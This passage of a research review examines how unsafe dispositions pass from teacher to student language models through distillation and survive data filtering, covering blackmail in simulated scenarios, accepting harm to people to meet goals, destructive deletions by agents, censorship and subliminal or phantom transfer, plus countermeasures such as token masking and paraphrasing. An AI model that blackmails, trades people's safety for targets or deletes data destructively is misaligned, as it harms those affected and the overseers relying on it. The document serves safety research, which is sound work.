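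The table also shows why filtering fails. Whether the student acquires the trait depends on the answers to the selected prompts if they are in the training data, and on the other answers if they are not. Deleting Gemini's answers about dates removes the worst examples but leaves the student with no examples of how to treat a date correctly, so it relies on what it learned from over 9,000 other Gemini answers. Replacing the deleted answers gives it good examples. The team had already seen negative emotion survive filtering in Gemini's own SFT data, and describes related behaviour as "leaking in" when a filter removes the obvious cases.

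The evidence is clearer for date confusion than for blackmail. The team repeated the experiment with 210 prompts where either answer refused, 89 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix where either answer refused, and 2,327 prompts where either answer mentioned that the situation might be a simulation. None of these changes affected date confusion more than expected, which suggests that the date prompts have a special role. But almost all of them affected blackmail. Adding Gemini's answers to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

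The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to roleplay, and that a student which learns to roleplay will also blackmail. This is plausible in a contrived scenario, where the model may treat the emails as a story and play the villain. But if answers to refused requests can also raise the blackmail rate, roleplay is probably not the only cause.

### Why the trait survives filtering

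The team began with seven possible explanations. Swapping the answers ruled out some of them for date confusion and blackmail:

| Explanation | How it would defeat a filter | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses weak versions of the trait, and the student generalises from them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated answers carry the trait | Unlikely in its strict form |
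| Persona from pretraining | The student learns that it is Gemini and copies what it has read about Gemini | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| Persona from SFT | All the answers together imply a kind of assistant that also has the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
| Gaps in the prompts | No prompt shows how to behave in the test situation, so pretraining decides | Ruled out as the main cause, but possible for negative emotion |
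| Bad prompts | Certain prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Ruled out as the main cause, but possible for negative emotion |
| Fixed by pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Ruled out, because the Olmo data did not |

The two remaining explanations are hard to tell apart. If Gemini often checks whether a user's premises are real, a student might learn the habit from hundreds of mild cases and apply it to dates, or it might infer that the assistant is distrustful and behave that way. The team considers the smooth rise in date confusion mild evidence for the second explanation, the persona account, but a rise also fits the first, since mild examples would have more effect as their number grew.

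Two observations count against subliminal learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different weights, which usually prevented transfer in the experiments with number sequences. Students also expressed less date confusion than their teachers but blackmailed more often, so they didn't simply copy their teachers' scores.

Neither observation is conclusive. Two Gemini models might be similar enough to be "behaviourally matched", the looser condition in Cloud and colleagues' *Nature* paper, and the shared-weights theorem doesn't require student and teacher to end up with the same score. There is a stronger reason for doubt: the student learned from ordinary answers on ordinary subjects, which contained plenty of visible habits it could pick up. A test with a student and teacher from unrelated model families would also help.

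### Repeating the experiments with open models

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) provides such a test. Working independently, Conmy generated answers to 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo mixture and used LoRA to train students from a different model family than the teacher. In *Hereditary Weights*, he also released 77 sets of weights so that others can repeat the tests. The post is informal too, and automated raters again did the scoring.

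His blackmail experiment is the closest to Google DeepMind's. The teacher was Gemma-4-31B, which blackmailed almost every time in a version of the scenario where the model's instructions to serve American interests conflict with the company's plans. The student was Nemotron-3-Super, a chat model from Nvidia with 120 billion parameters. Conmy identified 844 roleplay prompts, 4.2% of the data, and either deleted them or had Qwen3.5-9B answer them:

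| Nemotron student | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Before distillation | 4.7% |
| Trained on all of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Roleplay prompts answered by Qwen | 8.7% |

Replacing the answers removed about four-fifths of the increase, while deleting the prompts had no effect. This reproduces Google DeepMind's central comparison using different models, and the increase appeared with all three training seeds (21% to 31%). Because the baseline is the untrained Nemotron, the comparison can't rule out that further training of any kind contributed to the increase. But changing 4% of the answers removed most of the increase, so most of it must have depended on what Gemma wrote.

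Blackmail did not pass to two smaller students. The blackmail rate of Qwen3.5-9B's pretrained version stayed at 0% to 1%, and Llama-3.2-3B produced one case in 30. Conmy attributes the Llama result to incompetence, since nearly half of that student's responses degenerated into gibberish or stray formatting. The Qwen result is harder to explain because that student did engage with the scenario. In one response, it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal and instead sent a colleague a warning about the company's strategy.

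### Negative emotion passes between families

For negative emotion, the teacher was Gemma-3-27B and the student was the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B. Conmy removed the 1,011 of 20,000 examples that a judge scored 1 out of 10 or higher for negative emotion. The student still expressed more negative emotion than a control student trained on answers from Llama-3.1-70B, and once responded to repeated rejection with "My mind is going around the drain".

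A stricter filter hardly helped. Conmy ran the judge several times and removed the 1,988 examples that at least one run had flagged. The student's average score was 0.63, compared with 0.68 after the single pass, and the results from different training seeds overlapped. Of the newly flagged examples, 93% never scored above 2, so the stricter filter was removing borderline cases. This makes it less likely that the trait passed through mild examples the judge could recognise, although a judge can miss signs that affect a student.

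These scores are low on a scale of 0 to 10. Most of the difference came from responses rated 1 or 2, and even the worst ones were less intense than the teacher's. Output length doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Gemma's students still scored higher than the control per character.

Conmy also tested whether Qwen had learned to identify itself as Gemma and then imitated how its pretraining data described Gemma's behaviour. He removed all responses that mentioned Google, Gemma, DeepMind or related names and trained another student on the rest. This student no longer identified itself as Gemma but expressed just as much negative emotion, which is direct evidence against that explanation, at least for this trait and student.

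The result differs from Google DeepMind's finding that the teacher hardly affected negative emotion. The prompts came from the same mixture, so they can't easily explain the difference. Gemma-3-27B may be a more extreme teacher, since it had the highest scores in Soligo and colleagues' tests. Or Gemini's base model may already tend towards negative emotion, leaving a teacher less to add. Training one student on both teachers' answers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

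### Censorship without Chinese subjects

The third trait Conmy tested was denial of facts that the Chinese government censors. The teacher was the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, and the student was the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B. The test had 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. An automated rater checked the answers against documented facts and counted how many the model actively denied.

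A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 training examples as sensitive in relation to China, and Conmy removed those. He then tried adding 660 new prompts about China, with answers from either Qwen or Gemma-3-27B, which is much more honest on these questions:

| Training data for the Llama student | Facts denied |
|---|---|
| None | about 1% |
| Qwen's answers, with China-related examples removed | about 35% |
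| Qwen's answers, plus 660 China prompts answered by Qwen | 48% |
| Qwen's answers, plus 660 China prompts answered by Gemma | about 5% |

Training on 660 explicit answers about China predictably changed what the student said about the country. The 35% is surprising because that student had seen almost nothing on the subject. But the 1% is a weak baseline for comparison, since a model that has only been pretrained may not answer the questions properly. Conmy also mentions early work by other researchers suggesting that general political content in the training data may be responsible. If so, the trait passed through related material that the classifier was not designed to detect, and a broader filter might have caught more of it.

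He could not study date confusion because none of the eight older Google models he tried expressed any doubt about documents dated 2026, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash in 64 attempts. His test may have been too small, since zero out of 64 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, or its documents may have been too plain. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, a reader reported finding some disbelief in two Gemma models, but not much more than in a Qwen model, and asked the team to publish its 800 prompts. The date confusion result, the cleanest in the original study, will lack independent replication until other researchers can use the same prompts.

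### When filtering does work

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested filters on more behaviours and found a case where filtering succeeds. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, helped supervise their project, so it isn't fully independent of DeepMind's.

The successful case used a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random only reduced this to 13.94%. When a language model chose the examples to remove, it found 97% of the bad advice, and the misalignment disappeared.

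They then used the same methods on seven habits that a small Olmo model seemed to acquire during SFT, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of a question and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training examples by their likely contribution to each habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Except for refusals, this generally reduced the habits no more than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not reduce how often the model produced such phrases. Training on programming problems alone also produced most of the habits.

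Rosser and Lee think the model had already learned many of these habits before SFT, as part of an assistant persona that almost any SFT data can bring out. The Olmo model they started from had seen a lot of instruction and reasoning data, and filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version that hadn't. Date confusion in Gemini is different, because the choice of SFT answers clearly did matter there. In both cases, though, filtering fails because the remaining examples are enough to produce the behaviour.

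Filtering therefore works best when the harmful examples form a separate group and nothing else in the data encourages the same behaviour. A teacher's own habits are unlikely to meet these conditions, because the teacher wrote every answer.

### Replacing a teacher for some prompts

To replace the teacher on only the prompts that influence a trait, a developer must know about the trait, know which prompts those are and have another teacher without it. Finding the prompts may be the hardest part. Google DeepMind guessed which groups of prompts to test, and Conmy says he didn't find it obvious beforehand that roleplay would matter for blackmail. A developer who hasn't discovered the behaviour has no reason to look for these prompts. Using a different teacher for all the prompts avoids the search, but only helps if the new teacher doesn't have the same trait.

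Google DeepMind also concludes that if a developer can give one model a desirable behaviour, perhaps through reinforcement learning, later models should be able to learn it from that model's answers. The team did not test this with a desirable trait. Conmy's experiment with China prompts supports a narrow version of this claim, because 660 honest answers from Gemma outweighed the influence of 20,000 answers from Qwen on those questions.

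His results also show that a good teacher for one purpose can be a bad one for another. Gemma-3-27B supplied the honest answers about China, but passed on negative emotion when it supplied all the answers. Qwen3.5-9B supplied the answers that reduced blackmail, but passed on censorship. A developer who replaces part of a teacher's data with another model's would need to test the student for both models' faults.

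## Teachers that capability and refusal tests cannot tell apart

Testing a student for its teacher's faults works only if the tests measure the right behaviour. In *Imprinting*, Yu-Chien Tang and An-Zi Yen made two versions of Qwen3-32B that scored almost the same on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and refusal, but one avoided harming people less than half as often as the other. Both versions answered the same science questions, and Tang and Yen trained students with different base models on the correct answers. The harm-accepting version's students accepted more harm than the other version's students. This is the most direct test so far of what happens when a teacher is chosen by performance and its unsafe behaviour is hidden.

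### How ManagerBench measures harm avoidance

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts a model in charge of an operation, such as a farm, and gives it a goal and two options. One option reaches the goal but exposes people to harm, such as minor injuries or eviction. The other protects them but performs worse. The scenarios describe the harm as statistically small and hard to trace, threaten the system with termination if it misses its targets, and mention that others in the industry already accept the risk.

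Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model chooses the harmless option. A model could score highly by rejecting anything that does damage, so the control scenarios put only cheap, replaceable objects at risk. Control pragmatism is the share of control scenarios in which the model goes ahead with the damaging option. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harm to people 95.9% of the time but went ahead in only 12.9% of the control scenarios. The figures for GPT-4o were 44.1% and 97.3%.

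Refusal tests measure whether a model helps a user who requests something harmful. ManagerBench tests how much harm a model will accept to achieve its goal when nobody has requested harm. Simhi and colleagues also asked models directly how harmful the options were, and the answers agreed with human judgements. A low score therefore reflects the model's priorities more than a failure to notice the harm.

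The scores depend on how the test is run, so only comparisons within one experiment are reliable. Simhi and colleagues report a harm avoidance score of 20.5% for Qwen3-32B, while Tang and Yen report 50.6%, possibly because they told the model to work through the trade-off step by step.

### How the teachers were made

Tang and Yen fine-tuned each teacher on 22 unfinished sentences, each with two possible endings. One sentence begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". In the cautious ending, the speaker holds the change until the risk is gone. In the other, the speaker considers two percent low enough to proceed. The harm-avoiding teacher learned the cautious endings, and the harm-accepting teacher learned the others.

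They used latent adversarial training, which makes a disposition harder to dislodge. Let $s_i$ be an unfinished sentence, $c_i$ the ending the teacher should learn and $\bar c_i$ the opposite ending. At each step, the method finds a small change $\delta_i$ to the activations in one layer that makes the opposite ending as likely as possible:

$$\delta_i = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\ \log p_\theta(\bar c_i \mid s_i, \delta)$$

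It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the teacher gives the intended ending despite this change:

$$\min_\theta\ -\sum_i \log p_\theta(c_i \mid s_i, \delta_i)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ was 10% of the typical size of the activations in that layer.

An earlier attempt shows why the experiment needed a control. Tang and Yen first trained a teacher to agree or disagree with statements about personality, and it accepted harm in 73.7% of scenarios, up from 47.4%. But a model trained in the same format on statements unrelated to safety or personality reached 65.3%, so the format alone had caused most of the change. With the new sentences, a control teacher that learned habits such as giving distances in metres did not differ significantly from the original model in harm avoidance.

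The table compares the finished teachers, including a second set based on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B:

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, harm-accepting | Qwen, harm-avoiding | Mistral, original | Mistral, harm-accepting | Mistral, harm-avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 74.2% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 72.2% | 70.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.6% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 54.5% | 57.6% | 60.1% |
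| IFEval (following instructions) | 84.3% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, HarmBench | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 19.0% | 19.5% | 23.0% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, SORRY-Bench | 29.1% | 30.7% | 31.4% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| Harm avoidance | 50.6% | 24.9% | 56.3% | 36.8% | 21.2% | 48.0% |
| Control pragmatism | 92.3% | 97.8% | 87.0% | 92.5% | 96.7% | 89.6% |

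On the first five tests, no teacher differed significantly from the model it came from. The harm-avoiding Qwen teacher even fulfilled slightly more SORRY-Bench requests than the harm-accepting one. But harm avoidance changed significantly in all four altered teachers.

The 22 sentences closely match the pressures in ManagerBench. Several are about small risks, harm that is hard to trace, or practices common in an industry. It is therefore unsurprising that the teachers differ greatly on this test. They may differ much less in other kinds of unsafe behaviour. The students, however, never trained on these sentences.

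### Matched answers to science questions

Tang and Yen started with 16,364 science and maths questions from two public datasets. They kept a question only if all four versions of a teacher, including the control, answered it correctly at least once, which left 6,943 questions for the Qwen teachers. They then took the first correct response to each remaining question from each of the original, harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. This gave three training sets with identical questions, no harmful requests and no refusals.

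This design rules out several other explanations for a difference between students, because no teacher contributed harder questions or more correct answers, and extra training of any kind would affect all three students alike. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, all trained by sequence distillation with LoRA. None shares a base model with either teacher, although Alibaba makes both Qwen models and Mistral makes both Mistral-Small and Ministral.

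### Results for six teacher-student pairs

The table gives each student's harm avoidance. The gap is the difference between the students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers, in percentage points.

| Teachers | Student | Before distillation | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
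| Qwen | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.0% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 |
| Qwen | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 26.6% | 30.8% | 44.3% | 13.5 |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 16.4% | 6.0 |
| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 30.7% | 0.3 |

With the Qwen teachers, the results for all three students fell in the expected order, and every student trained on an altered teacher differed significantly from its counterpart trained on the original. The two altered teachers were 31.4 points apart, and the gaps between their students were 48% to 88% as large.

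Transfer from the Mistral teachers was much weaker, at 1% to 51% of a 26.8-point difference. The three Granite students hardly differed. With Qwen2.5-7B, the harm-accepting teacher's student avoided harm slightly more often than the original teacher's student, the opposite of what transfer would produce. Tang and Yen did not find out why these teachers had less influence. A shared developer doesn't seem to increase transfer much, since the Mistral teachers affected Ministral less than the Qwen teachers did.

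Tang and Yen repeated the training with two more random seeds for two of the Qwen teachers' students. The gap ranged from 18.7 to 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.7 to 23.5 for Granite. The table shows the largest of the three results for both students, but the gap was clearly significant every time. The results for the other four pairs come from one seed each. Changing the seed sometimes moved a student's harm avoidance by 4 to 9 points, so the 6-point gap for Ministral and the Mistral teachers is weak evidence.

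A developer who only compared the student before and after distillation would have missed much of this effect, because the student seemed slightly safer afterwards. Granite's harm avoidance rose by 4.0 points after training on the harm-accepting Qwen teacher's answers. Training on the original teacher's answers raised it by 20.6 points, so the harm-accepting disposition left the student 16.6 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

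Distillation from a harm-avoiding teacher made the Qwen2.5-7B student more reluctant to cause any damage, which was not purely an improvement. The student went ahead in 85.4% of the control scenarios, down from 93.5% before distillation. The change was much larger in scenarios where people were at risk.

In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks. The harm-accepting teacher's student cited leading organisations' existing use of similar strategies and chose the faster routes, while the harm-avoiding teacher's student cited a duty to minimise harm and kept the safer ones.

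Tang and Yen also mixed the two students' weights, starting with the harm-avoiding teacher's student and adding a growing fraction of the difference between its weights and the other student's. The rate of harmful choices rose with the fraction. A random change of the same size had no comparable effect, so the two students' weights differ in a specific direction and not just by noise from training.

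### Refusal scores and the teacher's disposition

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench showed no consistent difference between students of harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 12.5% of HarmBench requests before distillation and 20.5% to 22.0% afterwards, depending on which of the three Qwen teachers had written the answers. Because the increase was similar for all three, distillation seems to have weakened the student's safeguards rather than passed on a teacher's behaviour. On SORRY-Bench, Granite became more likely to refuse after training on any Qwen teacher's answers.

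Ministral came closest to the pattern expected if the disposition affected refusals. It fulfilled 39.0% of HarmBench requests after training on the harm-accepting Qwen teacher's answers, 32.0% after the original teacher's and 29.5% after the harm-avoiding teacher's. The other two students of the Qwen teachers did not show this pattern. A developer who checks only refusals could therefore miss the change in harm avoidance in both the teacher and the student.

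### Choosing between these teachers by accuracy

Tang and Yen did not set up their experiment as a choice between teachers, so the following is a reading of their tables and not a result they claim. Suppose a developer trains a student on each teacher's answers and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on 1,131 held-out science and maths questions from MMLU-Pro:

| Teachers | Student | Original | Harm-accepting | Harm-avoiding | Teacher chosen |
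|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8% | 57.9% | 56.0% | Harm-accepting |
| Qwen | Ministral-8B | 46.9% | 44.5% | 44.5% | Original |
| Qwen | Granite-4.1-8B | 62.3% | 64.1% | 64.2% | Harm-avoiding |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.7% | 51.3% | 54.0% | Harm-avoiding |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 43.2% | 42.6% | 44.5% | Harm-avoiding |
| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 59.2% | 60.7% | 66.8% | Harm-avoiding |

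For Qwen2.5-7B with the Qwen teachers, choosing by accuracy selects the student with 31.0% harm avoidance over those with 45.6% and 58.7%. But in four of the six cases it selects the harm-avoiding teacher, although for Granite with the Qwen teachers the margin is a single question.

The accuracy differences between students of the Qwen teachers are also too small to rely on. The Qwen2.5-7B student answered 655 questions correctly with the harm-accepting teacher, 633 with the harm-avoiding teacher and 620 with the original. None of these differences is significant. Averaging over three seeds shrinks the harm-accepting teacher's lead over the harm-avoiding one to 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B. For Granite, averaging reverses the order and puts the harm-accepting teacher ahead by 0.2 points.

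Choosing between the two altered Qwen teachers by accuracy is therefore close to random. Yet averaged over the three seeds, the harm-avoiding teacher's students avoided harm more often than the other teacher's students, by 23 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 points for Granite. A different benchmark might rank a different teacher first without making the choice any safer. On 5,753 MMLU-Pro questions from other subjects, the original teacher's Qwen2.5-7B student scored highest, by a quarter of a point.

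Adding a refusal test would not have reliably told these teachers apart. Among the Qwen2.5-7B students of Qwen teachers, the student of the harm-accepting teacher fulfilled the fewest requests on HarmBench, but the student of the harm-avoiding teacher fulfilled the fewest on SORRY-Bench. Tang and Yen did not calculate GRACE or the rank-surprisal ratio for these teachers, so we don't know which teacher would have scored better on either.

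Running ManagerBench on the Qwen teachers before training any students would have revealed the difference and predicted the order of all three sets of students. The behaviour was hidden only because the other tests didn't measure it.

### Transfer when the student writes the answers

Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation, in which Qwen2.5-7B and Granite wrote their own answers to the 6,943 questions and a Qwen teacher scored them. Granite and the teacher split text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token. The researchers therefore divided each answer into the smallest pieces that begin and end at a token boundary for both models. If one model splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe" and the other into "uns" and "afe", the researchers compare the probabilities of the whole word.

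| Student | Scored by harm-accepting teacher | Scored by original teacher | Scored by harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

The figures are each student's harm avoidance, averaged over three seeds. The difference between the two altered teachers was significant in every case. The disposition can therefore pass between different base models even when the student never sees text the teacher wrote. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the difference came from the harm-accepting teacher, since the harm-avoiding teacher had almost the same effect as the original.

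The gaps of 7.4 and 9.1 points are much smaller than the averages of 23 and 20 points after sequence distillation. Askin and colleagues found the opposite in students that shared a base with their teacher, with on-policy distillation passing on more misalignment. Reverse KL may push a student with a different base too weakly towards unfamiliar behaviour. But Tang and Yen also used a learning rate ten times lower than for sequence distillation and did not tune their settings, so the comparison can't establish that reverse KL is the cause.

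The on-policy runs were also less useful to a developer. Granite acquired some of the teacher's disposition, but its accuracy fell below its starting level in all nine runs, partly because its answers grew longer and more of them reached the length limit or couldn't be parsed.

### Choosing a harmful tool

ManagerBench only requires the model to name an option, whereas *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) requires it to act by calling simulated tools. The safe tool always returns an error, while messages add pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of money. Another tool would complete the task, but the instructions warn the model about its harmful consequences. OpenAI's o4-mini used harmful tools in 15.8% of scenarios when the tools' names sounded harmful and in 59.3% when they sounded innocent.

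Tang and Yen gave this test to students of the Qwen teachers. These are the results with harmful-sounding names:

| Student | Teacher | Scenarios with any tool call | Harmful calls among those | Harmful calls in all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before distillation | 99.1% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 3.6% | 23.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-avoiding | 17.2% | 25.5% | 4.4% |
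| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 37.4% | 30.6% | 11.4% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Before distillation | 100.0% | 71.5% | 71.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 99.9% | 71.2% | 70.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-avoiding | 99.9% | 68.1% | 67.9% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 99.9% | 74.7% | 74.6% |

The harm-accepting teacher's students used the harmful tool more often, and the difference was significant under all six kinds of pressure. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, most of the difference comes from how often the students used any tool. The harm-accepting teacher's student called a tool in about twice as many scenarios, but when it did, it was only 1.2 times as likely to choose the harmful one. Distillation on written answers seems to have made this model less able or less inclined to use tools, which made it look much safer than before distillation.

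Granite kept using tools, so its 6.7-point difference is easier to interpret. But the benchmark counts unfinished scenarios as safe, and the harm-avoiding teacher's student left more scenarios unfinished. If unfinished scenarios counted as failures, the two Granite students would score about the same under five of the six kinds of pressure. When the tools had innocent-sounding names, the original teacher's Granite student used the harmful tool about as often as the harm-accepting teacher's student. These results agree with the ManagerBench results but add only modest support.

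### Agents that learn to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied the transfer of unsafe behaviour through trajectories, which are records of an agent's plans and tool calls. They trained a Llama agent to prefer destructive actions such as deleting files, then gave it 60 safe tasks, such as recording the results of a test. They removed every trajectory that contained a word like "delete", trained students on the rest, and tested the students in ambiguous situations, such as an account with unusual login activity.

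The revised version of *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reports that when teacher and student were the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% before training. These figures replace the 100% and 5% given in an earlier abstract.

Ordinary tests also failed to reveal this behaviour. On three capability benchmarks, the student scored within three points of the original model. When a task marked an account as protected, for example by a legal hold, students almost never took a destructive action. A test of whether the agent obeys explicit prohibitions would therefore have missed most of the change.

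Part of the effect was unrelated to the teacher's bias. Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on random harmless tasks, and its student still chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of trials. The teachers' short plans had apparently taught the students to act at once instead of investigating. In a more realistic test, where agents could investigate over several turns, 33.9% of episodes ended in destruction for the student of the biased teacher, compared with 11.2% for a control student trained on trajectories of the same format and 6.4% for the original model.

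The evidence for transfer between model families is much weaker. With a Qwen student, destructive choices rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5%, but the results for the three seeds were 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%. The average increase of 9.3 points is smaller than the 15.2 points that the harmless teacher added in Llama, and Dang and colleagues did not run a harmless-teacher control for Qwen. In a test with shell commands, a Qwen student's preference for one way of changing file permissions rose from 0% to 45%. This effect is larger, but the test had only 20 tasks and the preference is not dangerous in itself. *Imprinting* cites this study as earlier evidence of cross-family transfer, but its own results with the Qwen teachers are considerably stronger.

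Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the bias. When a language model checked the filtered data for any hint of deletion, it removed only one of 1,200 trajectories, and transfer did not fall. They suggest that the signal may lie in which tasks survived the keyword filter, because the filter discarded 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's trajectories and almost none of the control teachers'. If so, every remaining trajectory could be harmless while the collection still reflected the teacher's bias.

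### Why ordinary answers can cross between families

Number sequences rarely carried a trait between different base models, while correct answers to science questions did in several pairs. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar contrast in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They found some transfer between base models through numbers, but it was weak. In experiments they call phantom transfer, a teacher told to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests, and filters remove every answer that seems to mention or hint at that thing. Students with other base models can still acquire the preference. Later work found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers, so the text must have kept subtle traces of it.

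Science answers can carry more of these traces than lists of numbers can, because the teacher chooses what to emphasise, how confidently to state it and which words to use. A student from any model family can imitate those choices. This would explain the results in *Imprinting* without requiring the teacher and student to have similar weights, but nobody has yet identified such traces in its data.

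Training with LoRA may also have strengthened the effect. In phantom transfer, Feng and colleagues found that students trained with LoRA always acquired more of the preference than students trained by updating all their weights. Tang and Yen used LoRA, as did Dang and colleagues, so a developer who trains every weight might see less transfer from the same answers.

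## Attempts to block or undo the transfer

The countermeasure that takes the least effort is to test a candidate teacher before it writes any training data. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) suggest in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that such testing, and tracking where training data came from, may still work where inspecting the data fails. Cloud and colleagues likewise advise examining the origins of models and data. Other researchers have tried to stop a trait from passing to the student during distillation, or to remove it afterwards, with mixed results.

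### Testing the teacher first

Neither testing nor record-keeping reduces the student's capability. ManagerBench, which distinguishes the two altered Qwen teachers, has 2,604 items, so running it takes far less computation than distilling a model.

A developer testing a teacher has to know which disposition to look for. A test of harm avoidance won't reveal political censorship or a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Testing the teacher also doesn't predict how much of a disposition will pass to a student. The altered Mistral teachers differed almost as much as the Qwen ones but passed on much less of the difference. Developers therefore need to test the student as well.

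Developers can use records of the data's origin to identify which models to test and whether any of them shares a base model with the student, which is seldom clear from the text itself. Developers also don't always report a safety check on the data. DeepSeek, for example, didn't report one for the data used to train R1's students.

### Leaving out divergence tokens

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen tested whether they could keep a teacher's answers but skip the few tokens that carry its disposition. They compared the most probable next tokens of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding Qwen teachers at every position, and counted a divergence token wherever only the teacher that wrote the answer predicted the token that was there. The student then trained with the loss

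$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 at divergence tokens and 1 everywhere else. The student still reads the masked tokens as context but doesn't learn to write them.

About 2% of positions were divergence tokens, and most were ordinary words, punctuation or formatting. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's. A list of banned words therefore wouldn't have the same effect. As a control, Tang and Yen masked an equal number of random positions where the teachers agreed. The table gives the students' harm avoidance:

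| Student | Positions masked | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

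Masking had no significant effect on accuracy. However, the smaller gap overstates how much masking helps a developer using the harm-accepting teacher. That teacher's Qwen student improved by less than a percentage point, while the original teacher's student avoided harm 45.6% of the time. Nearly all of the reduction in the gap came from the original teacher's student becoming less cautious. The masked Qwen gap is also within the range that different training seeds produced without masking. The Granite result is more encouraging, because masking moved the harm-accepting teacher's student about halfway to the original teacher's student, which avoided harm 44.7% of the time.

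The method needs a second teacher that closely resembles the first but lacks its fault. Tang and Yen had such a teacher because they had made both. A developer who had both could usually distil from the one without the fault instead. If the two teachers were unrelated, many divergence tokens would probably reflect differences in style, so masking them might remove useful training along with the fault.

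Schrodi and colleagues got a stronger result with number sequences, where masking divergence tokens largely suppressed the transfer. Tang and Yen point out that a list of numbers leaves many positions open, while a worked solution constrains most of them. The definition of a divergence token also misses some differences between teachers. In the earlier toy example, both teachers would most often write *fix*, so that position would not count, even though one teacher is nine times as likely as the other to write *hide*.

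*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measures how concentrated the signal is by comparing each token's probability under prompts that give the teacher a trait with its probability under neutral prompts. On average, the five most affected tokens in a sequence accounted for 71% of the total difference for malicious responses and 67% for a preference for owls. This explains why masking a few tokens can have a large effect, but about 30% of the difference is spread over the other tokens.

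### Rewriting and paraphrasing

Another approach is to have a different model reword the teacher's answers. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase the Qwen teachers' answers, leaving the final answer line unchanged. They then kept only questions for which every rewritten answer was still correct. The table shows results for two of the rewriters, calculated from the changes they report:

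| Student | Rewriter | Gap between teachers' students | Harm avoidance, harm-accepting teacher's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 27.7 | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B | 17.3 | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B | 26.5 | 20.1% |
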